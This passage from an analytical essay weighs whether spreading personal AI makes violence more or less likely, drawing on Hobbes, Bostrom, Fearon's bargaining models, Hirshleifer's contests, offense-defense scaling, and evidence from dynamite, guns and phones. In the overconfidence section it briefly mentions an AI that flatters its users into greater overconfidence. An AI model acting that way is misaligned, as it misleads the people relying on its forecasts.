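In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson questions the common claim that technology is making it easier for small groups to do great damage. He writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He also warns against basing policy on very unlikely but extreme scenarios.

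That demand is fair for anyone who says the danger has been growing for years. It weakens Bostrom's argument less, because he treats his hypothesis as open and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A black ball could follow a long flat trend. But if a flat trend can't weaken the argument, the argument is also hard to test, and people should want stronger evidence before they accept very burdensome remedies.

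### Fear among equals

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the second route to violence, which doesn't require an apocalyptic residual, in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651). He starts from the claim that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with the help of allies.

Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. If two farmers want the same field, each thinks he can win it and knows that the other thinks so too. Even a farmer who would be content with his own land has to worry that others will join forces to take it. Hobbes thinks the farmer's most reasonable way to be secure is "anticipation", or overpowering the others before they become dangerous. So people fight for gain and out of distrust. Hobbes adds that they also fight for reputation, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

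Hobbes's definition of war includes any time when people are known to be ready to fight and nobody has any assurance that they won't. He compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days, not a shower or two. By this definition, a town where everyone's AI agent was preparing attacks on the neighbours would already be at war.

However, Hobbes was describing people who live without "a common power to keep them all in awe". There would still be police if everyone had AI. If the state can still protect the farmer, he has no need to attack first, so Hobbes's argument supports Zuckerberg's wish for police forces with more compute than criminals. The argument counts against wide distribution where no authority can identify or stop an attacker. That is often the case between states, and it could become the case within a state if AI made anonymous attackers much harder to catch.

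Hobbes also thought that armed equality was less harmful among rulers than among individuals. Kings point their weapons at one another all the time, he wrote, but this protects the work of their subjects. But Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

Whether equals strike first depends a great deal on their weapons. Bostrom gives the example of the Cold War, when American war plans leaned towards hitting the Soviet nuclear arsenal first in a crisis until the mid-1960s. Then both sides acquired forces that could survive an attack, notably missiles on submarines, and striking first no longer offered safety. If submarines had been easy to find, each side would have had a reason to fire early for fear that the other would. Bostrom calls this situation "safe first strike",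 and it can lead to disaster even if everyone would prefer peace.

The same reasoning applies to smaller rivals. Suppose two shipping companies each have an AI that could shut down the other's computers. If the victim could restore its systems in an hour and hit back, both companies have good reason not to attack. If the first attack would also disable the victim's AI, a nervous manager may attack first. The companies are equally powerful in both cases. A balance of power keeps the peace more reliably when both sides can survive a first attack, and equal access to AI doesn't guarantee that they can.

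Submarines could stabilise the Cold War partly because weapons changed slowly. An AI that could invent weapons and build a better AI would keep changing them. A gun gives its owner a fairly fixed amount of power, so others know roughly what to expect from him. The owner of such an AI might have a weapon next month that nobody can defend against. Everyone else would have to find a defence against every new weapon in time, because an attacker would need only one they had missed. Whoever was ahead would also have a reason to act before somebody overtook him.

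If that is right, there may be no stable balance among many owners. Either one of them wins, or somebody becomes strong enough to stop the rest from developing such weapons. The second outcome requires concentrating a great deal of power, which wide distribution was meant to prevent.

This argument doesn't apply to today's open-weight models, so a person could accept it and still want companies to release them. It also depends on defenders falling behind. Their AIs would be improving too, so an attack that would be devastating against today's defences might fail against the defences in place when it happens. An attacker who has a design still needs time and materials to build and test the weapon, which gives other people a chance to notice. That chance may be small for malicious software, which needs no factory, and larger for anything that requires specialised equipment.

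### The dangers of the remedies

Since threats don't deter the apocalyptic residual, Bostrom considers how to catch attackers while they are still preparing. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around their neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

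Bostrom doesn't say anyone should build it. Such a system could protect a despot from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone else. People who knew everything was being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. But a government that waited until the danger was clear might have only hours or days left to act. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, though he admits that even this might make oppression more likely.

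Domestic surveillance doesn't stop governments from attacking one another, so Bostrom also considers a global authority strong enough to settle their disputes over vital interests. If a harmful ideology captured that authority, there might be no country left outside its control to show that people could live differently.

Concentrating AI in a few hands would reduce the number of people who could misuse it. It might also make rulers kinder, because much past cruelty came from fear of rivals or competition for resources. A ruler with no rivals and a superhuman AI would have little to fear and could be generous while giving up almost nothing. But nobody could correct him if he wasn't. Leopold II of Belgium faced a constitution and a parliament at home but almost no restraint in the Congo, where an enormous number of people died under his regime's system of forced labour for rubber. A ruler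 with capable machines wouldn't need forced labour, but he wouldn't need his subjects either. Concentration also gives people and governments a strong reason to fight over who will control the best AI.

Amodei worries about this too. Autocrats today rely on people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, but an AI-run police force might not refuse. Although he warns at length about lone attackers, he writes that people should probably worry substantially more about powerful groups that use AI to seize or keep control. So he can't be counted as a supporter of concentration in general.

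Joy preferred relinquishment, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies. He pointed to the United States, which gave up its biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries. But that was a government programme, and Joy saw that relinquishing commercial technologies would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, which companies and individuals would resist as a loss of privacy and freedom. Bostrom thinks that stopping technological development in general is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours holding back a few especially dangerous lines of work.

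Narrower measures intrude less. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own machine. Amodei wants the law to require such companies to screen their orders. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing genetic sequence from a pandemic virus. Zuckerberg largely agrees with Amodei on this point, as he also wants tighter control of dangerous materials. Such controls can stop an attacker with an excellent AI if he still needs something that a supplier can refuse to sell him.

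## What simple mathematical models show

Altman expected good people to contain the bad ones because there are more of them, while Amodei fears that a single attacker could be enough. Who is right depends partly on how many people would attack and how often a defence would stop them. Mathematical models can show how much each of those numbers matters, though they can't supply the numbers themselves.

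### Many people who might each cause a catastrophe

Suppose N people each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and they act independently. The chance that one particular person doesn't cause a catastrophe is 1 − p, and the chance that nobody does is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The yearly risk is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a billion people have the means and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of using them in a given year, the chance that at least one person does so that year is 63%. The risk is below 100% because several people would act in some years and nobody would in others. If each person's chance is one in a trillion, the yearly risk is 0.1%, which adds up to about 10% over a century. Almost everyone is peaceful in both cases, and no survey could measure the difference between the two populations.

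The peaceful majority makes a difference only if it stops attacks. A defence that stops 99% of attempts cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 63% to about 1%. Even at that rate, a society has only about an even chance of lasting 70 years without one.

The benefit of a partial safeguard depends on the initial risk. If everyone's chance of causing a catastrophe is halved, a yearly risk that starts at 1% falls to 0.5%, and one that starts at 63% falls to 39%. But if ten attacks are expected each year, halving that number lowers the risk of at least one only from 99.995% to 99.3%. For a similar reason, Bostrom expected little benefit from halving the number of would-be attackers.

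Sotos, a physician, applied the same formula to engineered disease in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). He suggests that astronomers have found no other civilisations because civilisations may not last long once they master biotechnology. In his formula, E is the number of people, groups or states with the means to end civilisation, and P is the yearly chance that each one uses them. The chance that civilisation survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), which falls to one half after about 0.7/(E × P) years.

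Sotos puts E at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how far biotechnology could raise it, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. The papers listed more than 1.5 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more. These people can't end civilisation now, but they might be able to with some future technique. If such a technique let 10,000 people end civilisation, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so each year, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years and a 1% chance of ending within ten. If all 180,000 could use it, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about 40 years.

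Personal AI could raise E, the number of people able to end civilisation, well beyond those who publish research. If E were a billion and P, the yearly chance that any one of them does so, stayed the same, the formula would give civilisation an even chance of lasting two and a half days. That figure depends on P, which nobody has measured. Sotos chose his values of P to illustrate the formula, so his results show what would follow if those values were right and are not forecasts.

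Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes every attack succeeds and the first one ends civilization, so nobody learns from a near miss. It also assumes that E stays constant, which makes the results too optimistic if the technology is spreading. Sotos calculates that if E grew by 1% a year, a civilization with an even chance of lasting 600 years would instead have an even chance of lasting about 190.

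Uncertainty about P also changes the results. Sotos writes that letting P vary around its average would only make survival less likely. That is true if P differs between people and the average is known, but not if the average is unknown. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody would ever launch an attack, and a 10% chance that each of a billion people has a yearly chance of one in 100 million of doing so. The average is still one in a billion, but the risk in the first year is 10% instead of 63%. The cumulative risk hardly rises after that, because a first year without an attack would be strong evidence that nobody wants to attack. A few years without an attack when very many people clearly had the ability would therefore be much more reassuring than a century without one when few people had it.

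The example of a defence that stops 99% of attempts also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, so every attacker has a 1% chance of getting through. But if the defence fails because one method of attack works, the first person to find that method can tell the others, and the defence may soon stop hardly anyone. Sotos argues that if there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, people could develop a new defence every year and remain exposed for a million years. He adds that a defence has to reach people before the disease does. Letting everyone decide when to take a remedy could speed this up, but he thinks no government has ever trusted its population that much.

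### Well-meaning mistakes

The same arithmetic applies to people who want to do good. Suppose 20 laboratories each discover how to make a virus more contagious and must decide whether to publish. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has an independent 10% chance of misjudging this. A single laboratory would probably keep the secret. With 20, the chance that at least one publishes, which is enough to reveal the method, is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

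Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when any one of several altruistic people can act alone, and each relies on their own judgement, somebody acts more often than is best. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so may have paid too much. Similarly, when several laboratories could publish the same result, the one that does so is often the one that most overestimated the benefits.

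Bostrom and colleagues recommend conformity, meaning that each actor should be less willing to act alone than its own judgement would suggest. If the 20 laboratories voted and published only if a majority agreed, the chance of publication would be less than one in a million.

But conformity can also prevent good actions. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, defends people who act alone. Suppose 20 employees know that their company is hiding a dangerous fault in its cars, and each has only a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that the public finds out is again 88%, whereas a majority vote would almost certainly keep the fault secret. Giving more people the power to act alone makes both good and bad actions more likely, and it is most dangerous when nobody can undo the action.

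Personal AI would let more people take drastic steps, but it might also make their mistakes less independent. If all 20 laboratories followed advice from the same AI, and that advice had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of publication would be 10% instead of 88%. But a faulty AI could give thousands of people the same bad advice at once.

### Bargaining over something both sides want

Most quarrels are about something both sides want, so a deal is possible. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben settled their dispute over the drums because a payment left both of them better off than continuing to quarrel. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why governments don't always settle too, since war destroys things they could have divided.

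Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins 60% of the time, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, so A will accept any share above 0.5. B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so B will accept any split that gives A less than 0.7. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both of them than fighting. In general, if A wins with probability p and the sides' costs are cA and cB, this bargaining range runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is the combined cost of fighting, because that is what the two sides save by not fighting.

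The prize has to be divisible for this to work, and some prizes don't look divisible. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who should take the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold. But people can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who allocated construction contracts by lottery to avoid a war. Powell (2006) argues that apparent indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because the difficulty is getting the loser to respect the result.

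If A's chance of winning rose to 90%, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war would move to between 0.8 and 1. In this model, therefore, the balance of power doesn't by itself determine whether the two sides fight. Fearon's explanations cover why they might fail to agree on a settlement within the range, or be unable to trust each other to keep to one.

#### Overconfidence and secrets

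Suppose A thinks it will win 75% of the time, while B thinks A will win only 45% of the time. A demands at least 0.65, and B will concede at most 0.55. No deal can satisfy both, because the gap between their forecasts (0.3) is larger than their combined losses from fighting (0.2).

Fearon objects that this is only half an explanation, because two rational governments could compare their information and reach the same forecast. They often don't, because each has secrets and a reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's weaknesses and knew more about its own untested army. It couldn't simply tell the Russians how strong it was, because they had no reason to believe such a claim, and explaining its plan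 would have let them prepare.

Personal AI could reduce honest overconfidence. If two neighbours put the same facts to the same accurate AI, they should get the same forecast. An AI that flatters its users would make them more overconfident, though, and even an accurate one can't use facts that the other side is hiding. In principle, both sides could reveal their secrets to a neutral AI that told them only the odds, but they would have to trust whoever ran it. Secrecy may also become a bigger problem as power comes to depend on software, because hacking tools are harder for a rival to spot than tanks.

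#### Cheaper fighting

If each side's losses from fighting fall from 0.1 to 0.01, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.59–0.61. A deal is still possible, but a disagreement of more than two percentage points about the chance of winning is enough to rule it out.

A lower cost of fighting also encourages people to bargain harder. Suppose A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows only that B's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. A demand of 0.6 carries no risk of a fight. But if fighting would cost A 0.1, A does better on average by demanding 0.65, which B will reject 25% of the time. If A's own cost falls to 0.02, A's best demand is 0.69, and the risk of a fight rises to 45%. In both cases A is rational and would prefer a deal to a fight.

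Personal AI could make bargaining harder, probably most clearly by reducing what an attacker stands to lose. An attack by AI agents may cost a few dollars of computing time and expose nobody on the attacker's side to injury. If the victim can't identify the attacker, the attacker's reputation may not suffer either. Easier negotiation helps people find deals that both sides prefer to fighting, but it doesn't widen the range of such deals.

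#### Shifts in strength

Two sides may agree about who would win today and still fight because the balance is about to change. Suppose A and B share an income of 1 a year for ten years, and the winner of a fight gets all the income from then on. Fighting costs each side 1. B has a 70% chance of winning a fight now, but only a 20% chance from next year.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, and A can expect 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. The total income is 10, so a deal that gave B 7 and A 3 would be better for both. But A can hand over at most 1 in the first year. After that, fighting for the remaining nine years would be worth only 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8 to B, so A could offer 0.8 and B would have to accept it. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.8 to B, less than the 6 it can expect from fighting now. B attacks to avoid the terms it would have to accept once A is stronger, even if it has no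 reason to fear an attack by A.

Fearon's own version has no final year. In it, δ is how much a side values next year's income compared with this year's, and p1 and p2 are the rising side's chances of winning now and later. The declining side attacks when δp2 − p1 is greater than cB(1 − δ)², where cB is its cost of war. A large enough shift in strength can therefore outweigh a substantial cost of war. Fearon thinks this problem has been more common than fear of a surprise attack. In 1914, for example, German leaders were more willing to risk war because they expected Russia to keep growing stronger.

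Fast progress in AI could make such shifts in power larger and more sudden. If one company expects its rival to have a much better model in six months, it has a reason to act now, and a promise of restraint from the rival may not reassure it. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. Supporters of wide distribution have a better argument here than in mutual checking, because a lab that shared its advances as it made them would give others less reason to stop it. But slow or partial sharing would leave some of those others behind during the period when they had most to fear.

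#### Surprise attacks

In Fearon's example of a surprise attack, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. In the model, suppose A has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 45% chance if B does, and each side still loses 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute by fighting. A needs at least a 0.65 share to stay peaceful, but B will attack if A gets more than 0.55. No division keeps both sides peaceful, because the advantage of attacking first (0.3) exceeds their combined loss from fighting (0.2).

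Fearon doubts a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overestimated the value of attacking first, they didn't conclude that someone would attack regardless of any agreement. They had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks a first-strike advantage usually does harm by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes a bluff or a bad forecast more likely to end in war. Personal AI would narrow that range further in cases like the two shipping companies, if the first attack disabled the victim's AI.

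#### People who want to fight

The model assumes that both sides lose by fighting, but someone who wants to kill gains from it. If A valued the fight itself at 0.3 and had a 60% chance of winning, A would demand at least 0.9, and B would still offer no more than 0.7. Better negotiation cannot close that gap, so the model is of little use for understanding the apocalyptic residual. It also treats each side as a single person who bears the losses, although leaders often send other people to fight.

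Particular wars are hard to predict even when the assumptions hold. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. States always have secrets and reasons to bluff, yet they are usually at peace, so whether a given war breaks out is partly a matter of chance.

### Contests between equals

Fearon's basic model treats each side's chance of winning as fixed, but either side can improve its chance by spending more on fighting and less on everything else. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Hirshleifer (1995) studied this choice among rivals who can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. His examples include Chicago gangs during Prohibition, gold miners defending their claims and male elephant seals fighting over females. Unlike Hobbes, he thinks anarchy can be orderly, and he asks when that order lasts.

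If A and B put efforts FA and FB into fighting, A's share of the resources is:

FA^m / (FA^m + FB^m)

The number m is the decisiveness of conflict, or how strongly extra effort affects the result. If A puts in twice as much effort as B, A gets 59% when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1, and 89% when m is 3.

Decisiveness determines whether equality lasts, because whoever wins more this year can spend more on fighting next year. Suppose both sides always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and A starts with twice as much as B. When m is 0.5, A's advantage falls from 2 to 1.41 after one year and 1.19 after two, so the sides become nearly equal. When m is 2, the advantage grows to 4 after one year, 16 after two and 256 after three. In this simplified version, rough equality lasts only if m is below 1. Hirshleifer similarly finds that anarchy lasts only when extra fighting effort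 brings strongly diminishing returns.

Hirshleifer also finds that the arrangement lasts only if people's incomes stay above the minimum they need to survive. If each side chooses how much to spend on fighting so as to have the most left over in the long run, two rivals will each spend a fraction m/(2 − m) of their resources on it, which is a third when m is 0.5 and 82% when m is 0.9. In a large crowd of equal rivals, each will spend more, close to a fraction m. Suppose m is 0.5 and everyone has resources worth 100 and needs 60 to live. Two rivals can survive because each keeps 67, but in a large crowd each keeps only about 50 and the arrangement breaks down. He expects either a formless scramble or a more organised system, such as a hierarchy, to replace it.

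So a stable balance among equals can be very wasteful, and adding more equals can increase the waste. If everyone's agents spent half their time guarding against everyone else's, the Uppsala count of battle deaths might be low, but people would still have good reason to want a police force.

AI could make one of the two conditions easier to meet and the other harder. If it made people much more productive, their incomes would be safely above the minimum. But if a small lead in AI let its owner improve the system faster than anyone else, m would be above 1 and equality would collapse, as in Zuckerberg's example of a lab that overtakes the rest of the world with 2% of its compute. Nobody has measured m for conflicts between AI users, but it is probably lower in a dispute over a tenancy deposit than in a race to build better AI.

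The model's weak point is its formula for success. If B makes no effort, A can take everything with the smallest possible effort, so two disarmed sides would each be tempted to rearm, and true peace is impossible by assumption. Hirshleifer pointed out in another paper that success might depend on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. In that case, an undefended owner might keep part of his property because the attacker gets tired or can't find all of it.

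That change can produce peace. In one common version of the difference formula, one extra unit of effort raises A's share from 50% to 73%. If the prize is worth three units of effort, the extra share is worth about 0.7 units, less than the unit of effort required, and neither side arms. If the prize is worth five, the extra share is worth about 1.2 units, and a disarmed side has a reason to start arming. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) shows that the difference formula can lead to peace, submission, insurgency or war. The prediction therefore depends on the choice of formula, which nobody can yet check against evidence about AI.

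### More investment by both sides

In the ratio formula, each side's chance of winning stays the same if both double their efforts. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that doubling both can change who has the advantage. This matters for personal AI because it would greatly increase how much work attackers and defenders can do.

Their clearest example is the search for "zero days", software flaws that the makers and users of the software don't know about. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D of them at random. As long as neither side has found them all, the number that the attacker can expect to use is:

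A × (N − D) / N

If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, they will mostly find different ones, so the attacker has about nine to use. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25. If each finds 90, the attacker again has about nine, because the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker found. If each finds all 100, the attacker has none. Equal growth in effort helps the attacker until each side has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. Even a much stronger attacker who finds every flaw has only ten to use once the defender has fixed 90.

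Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. An army with few troops can't guard its whole border, so the attacker can concentrate on a weak point. By a traditional rule of thumb, the attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender at that point. As both armies grow, the defender eventually fills the border so densely that the attacker can't fit enough troops anywhere to break through. In 1940, Germany got around the Maginot Line, France's fortified line, partly because France had not extended it along the Belgian border, and cost seems to have been a significant reason for that. If both countries had spent twice as much, France's defence might have done considerably better.

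The defender will eventually gain the advantage if there are a limited number of ways to attack and it can cover all of them so well that almost every attack fails. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat this condition as sufficient but not necessary. Missile defence probably doesn't allow such complete coverage, so attack may keep gaining as both sides invest more. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target and the defender fires two at every incoming missile. Each missile then has a 4% chance of getting through. If the attacker fires ten missiles, 0.4 get through on average. If it fires 1,000, 40 get through, even though the defender also fires a hundred times as many interceptors. Defensive drones might do better, because they can hover around a target and each can stop several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

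They leave attacks with pathogens for future work. Sotos gives a reason for pessimism about vaccines, since influenza A has about 880 million possible variants that differ in two letters of its genetic code. Only a tiny fraction would work as distinct viruses, but that could still be far too many to prepare for one at a time. Buterin's cleaner air could protect against many of them at once, so whether attack or defence has the advantage may depend on which kind of defence people build.

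The software model optimistically assumes that programmers add no new flaws. If defenders fix 50 flaws a year while AI-written code adds another 50, they may never reach the point where more effort helps them. The model also treats finding a flaw as the same as fixing it, although places like the rural clinic may be slow to install patches.

The model also assumes that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently, which is probably too pessimistic. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that highly optimised tools may find many of the same flaws. A defender who uses the same open-weight AI model as an attacker, and runs it first and as thoroughly, can find most of what the attacker finds. Wide distribution of one tool might then favour defence, while an attacker would gain an advantage from a tool that nobody else has.

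The effect of a shift towards attack is also less obvious for welfare than for security. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks cheaply. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need expensive forces to keep the peace and the wars that still occur are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. This last result wouldn't apply to a weapon that could kill millions in a single attack.

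### Inputs that turn peace into conflict

The table uses the numbers from the worked examples. The thresholds follow from the models' assumptions, and nobody has measured which side of them a society with personal AI would be on.

| Model | Input | Where the result changes |
|---|---|---|
| Many actors | Number of capable people multiplied by each one's yearly chance of an attack that gets past the defences | Yearly risk is 0.1% when the product is 0.001, 1% when it is 0.01 and 63% when it is 1 |
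| Bargaining, with different forecasts | Gap between the two sides' forecasts | No deal is possible once the gap exceeds the combined cost of fighting |
| Bargaining, with a first-strike advantage | Extra chance of winning from attacking first | No truce is safe once the extra chance exceeds the combined cost of fighting |
| Bargaining, with a coming shift in strength | Size of the shift | The declining side attacks once fighting now is worth more than the most it can get by waiting |
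| Contest | Decisiveness, m | Equality lasts below 1 and collapses above it, and it also fails if fighting leaves people too little to live on |
| Scaling | Share of flaws that each side has found | Equal growth in effort favours attack up to half and defence after that |

One change can affect two of these inputs, with opposite effects on the risk of conflict. Suppose every company gets an AI that blocks 99% of cyberattacks. In the many-actors model, the risk from anonymous attackers falls steeply. But a company that no longer fears retaliation also loses less by starting a fight, which could make it more aggressive towards its rivals. In the bargaining example, cutting A's cost of fighting from 0.1 to 0.02 raised the risk of a fight from 25% to 45%.

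## What happened when earlier technologies gave individuals more power

Researchers have studied what happened when earlier technologies, such as explosives, guns and phones, spread widely. Violence rose in some cases and fell in others, depending on what the technology let people do and who else was around to respond.

### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

In *Power to the People*, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin asks why some weapons spread to terrorists and rebels while others stay with armies. She distinguishes closed technological revolutions, in which governments or other elites restrict access to a new technology, from open ones, in which anyone can buy it, use it and find new purposes for it. Nuclear weapons were a closed revolution and dynamite an open one. Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) review the book in *Roundtable XII-14*, which includes a reply from Cronin.

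Alfred Nobel invented dynamite to give industry an explosive more powerful than gunpowder and safer than nitroglycerin. He tried to control it through patents and his own factories, but competitors copied it, and as many as 125 varieties appeared. Governments were slow to regulate something that mines and railways relied on, even after accidents and attacks. Armies had little interest in dynamite because it was too unstable for long-range artillery. Revolutionaries such as Russia's Narodnaya Volya, which assassinated Tsar Alexander II in 1881, therefore got ahead of the military in making small bombs.

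Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives, according to War on the Rocks. Easy access to explosives probably helped the bombers. But factories, railways and political targets tend to be near cities, so the figure can't show how many bombings would have happened without a factory nearby.

The Soviet Union adopted the AK-47 rifle in the late 1940s, kept it secret and did not supply it to North Korea during the Korean War. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, then used it to win allies and as a kind of currency. China, Egypt, Poland and others were soon making it, and Yugoslavia worked out how to copy it. Cronin cites figures showing that rebels won 34.9% of their wars against governments between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950. She thinks the rifle was one cause among several. Colonial empires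 were collapsing in the same decades and the superpowers were funding rebellions abroad, so nobody can say how much of the increase the rifle caused.

Cronin finds that a weapon is more likely to spread to violent groups if it is cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and useful for several purposes. Being a powerful symbol also makes a weapon more likely to spread, as with the Kalashnikov, which appears on the flag of Mozambique. Technical quality matters less, and some better explosives and firearms never spread as widely.

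Cronin chose dynamite and the AK-47 because they had an unusually large effect on political violence. Her study is therefore good evidence about how such weapons spread, but it can't show how often an open technology leads to violence. Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, points out that nearly all the features on Cronin's list also make a technology useful to peaceful people. Avant adds that Cronin tends to assume governments use their power to limit violence, though new technology can also help governments commit it.

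### Guns and deterrence

The people in Cronin's study already wanted to fight, so American gun laws provide a more direct test of whether arming ordinary people deters attackers. A right-to-carry law lets nearly any adult who may legally own a handgun carry it hidden in public. Under a "shall-issue" law, the authorities must give a permit to anyone who meets basic conditions, while a "permitless" law requires no permit. Only five states had a right to carry at the start of the 1980s, according to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Parker's *Guns in Public* reports that 29 states have passed permitless laws since 2013. Because states changed their laws in different years, researchers can compare states that had changed their laws with states that had not.

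In a 1997 study of American counties from 1977 to 1992, the economists John Lott and David Mustard found that violent crime fell where states adopted right-to-carry laws. They estimated that there would have been about 1,570 fewer murders a year if the remaining states had adopted them in 1992. They attributed the fall to deterrence, arguing that because a robber can't tell who has a hidden gun, even people without one are safer. Altman and Zuckerberg similarly expect the many good users of AI to restrain the few bad ones.

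The result held up poorly as more years of data came in. One likely reason is that the crack cocaine epidemic of the late 1980s was worst in some big cities in states that had kept strict carry laws, which made the other states look better by comparison. In 2004 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that the evidence was not enough to show whether looser carry laws raised or lowered crime.

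John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber returned to the question in 2019 with data up to 2014. For each state that adopted a law, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states whose crime rate had closely followed that state's before the change. For example, if the mix has 500 violent crimes per 100,000 people ten years later and the real state has 570, the estimated effect of the law is an increase of 14%. On average, violent crime in the adopting states was about 13% to 15% higher after ten years than in their synthetic controls.

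RAND, an American research organisation, has repeatedly graded the evidence from all the gun-policy studies that meet its standards. RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) found only "limited" evidence that shall-issue concealed-carry laws increase violent crime, and inconclusive evidence on homicide. A later edition raised the grade to "supportive", the highest, according to Arnold Ventures' *Amid Shifting Legal and Political Landscapes*. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) concludes that states adopted these laws believing they would reduce violence, and that growing evidence suggests they increase it. The final scheduled edition, published in January 2026, covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first, according to RAND (2026).

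Most of this research is about shall-issue laws, but in July 2026 Parker published a study of eleven states that dropped the permit requirement between 2015 and 2019. In the twelve months after the change, violent crime rose by about 7% and gun assaults by about 12% compared with states that did not drop it. Assaults without guns did not change significantly, which makes a general crime wave a less likely explanation. However, gun assaults began rising after the laws passed but before they took effect. Parker thinks gun owners started carrying early, though something else could have increased both gun assaults and support for the laws. The eleven states were also less urban than average, and the estimates cover only one year.

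Some analysts still disagree. *State Level Firearm Concealed Carry Legislation and Rates of Homicide* (2019), which covers 1986 to 2015, found no significant link between looser carry laws and violent crime, and the Manhattan Institute's analysis also concludes that more guns left crime about the same. The dispute today is mostly over whether looser laws increase violent crime or leave it unchanged. Few recent studies support the large reduction that Lott and Mustard reported.

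Violence might rise when more people can carry guns, even if most permit holders are law-abiding. Donohue and three colleagues examined 47 large cities from 1979 to 2019 and found that violent gun crime rose by 29% after shall-issue laws, according to NCJA's *Study Finds Right to Carry Laws Lead to Higher Gun Crime*. They attributed roughly two-thirds of the increase in violent crime to stolen guns and less effective policing. A peaceful owner who leaves a pistol in a parked car can therefore contribute to a shooting. Similarly, someone could steal a peaceful person's AI account and use it for fraud, and police who must sort through far more suspicious activity may solve fewer cases.

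American criminals could already get guns, so right-to-carry laws mainly helped law-abiding people arm themselves too. That should have favoured deterrence, yet violence did not clearly fall. The evidence therefore weakens the claim that a peaceful majority will keep the peace simply because it is armed. It has less bearing on defences that block an attack, because a pistol protects its owner only by threatening or shooting the attacker. An AI system that repairs a clinic's software, for example, can make a cyberattack fail without threatening anybody.

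### Mobile phones in Africa and Iraq

Mobile phones are a closer comparison to AI than guns are, because they help almost any group do almost anything that requires communication. In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) divided Africa into 10,674 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and checked which had mobile coverage in 2007 and which had deadly organised violence in 2008. About 3.3% had such violence. After allowing for population, income, terrain and earlier conflict, they found that a typical square without coverage had about a 1% chance of violence. Coverage raised that chance by between half a percentage point and nearly three points, depending on the statistical model.

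Their explanation is that rebellion is hard to organise. Each fighter has a reason to let others take the risks, and scattered units have to attack and retreat at the right moment. Phones let commanders coordinate the units and check that fighters are doing their part.

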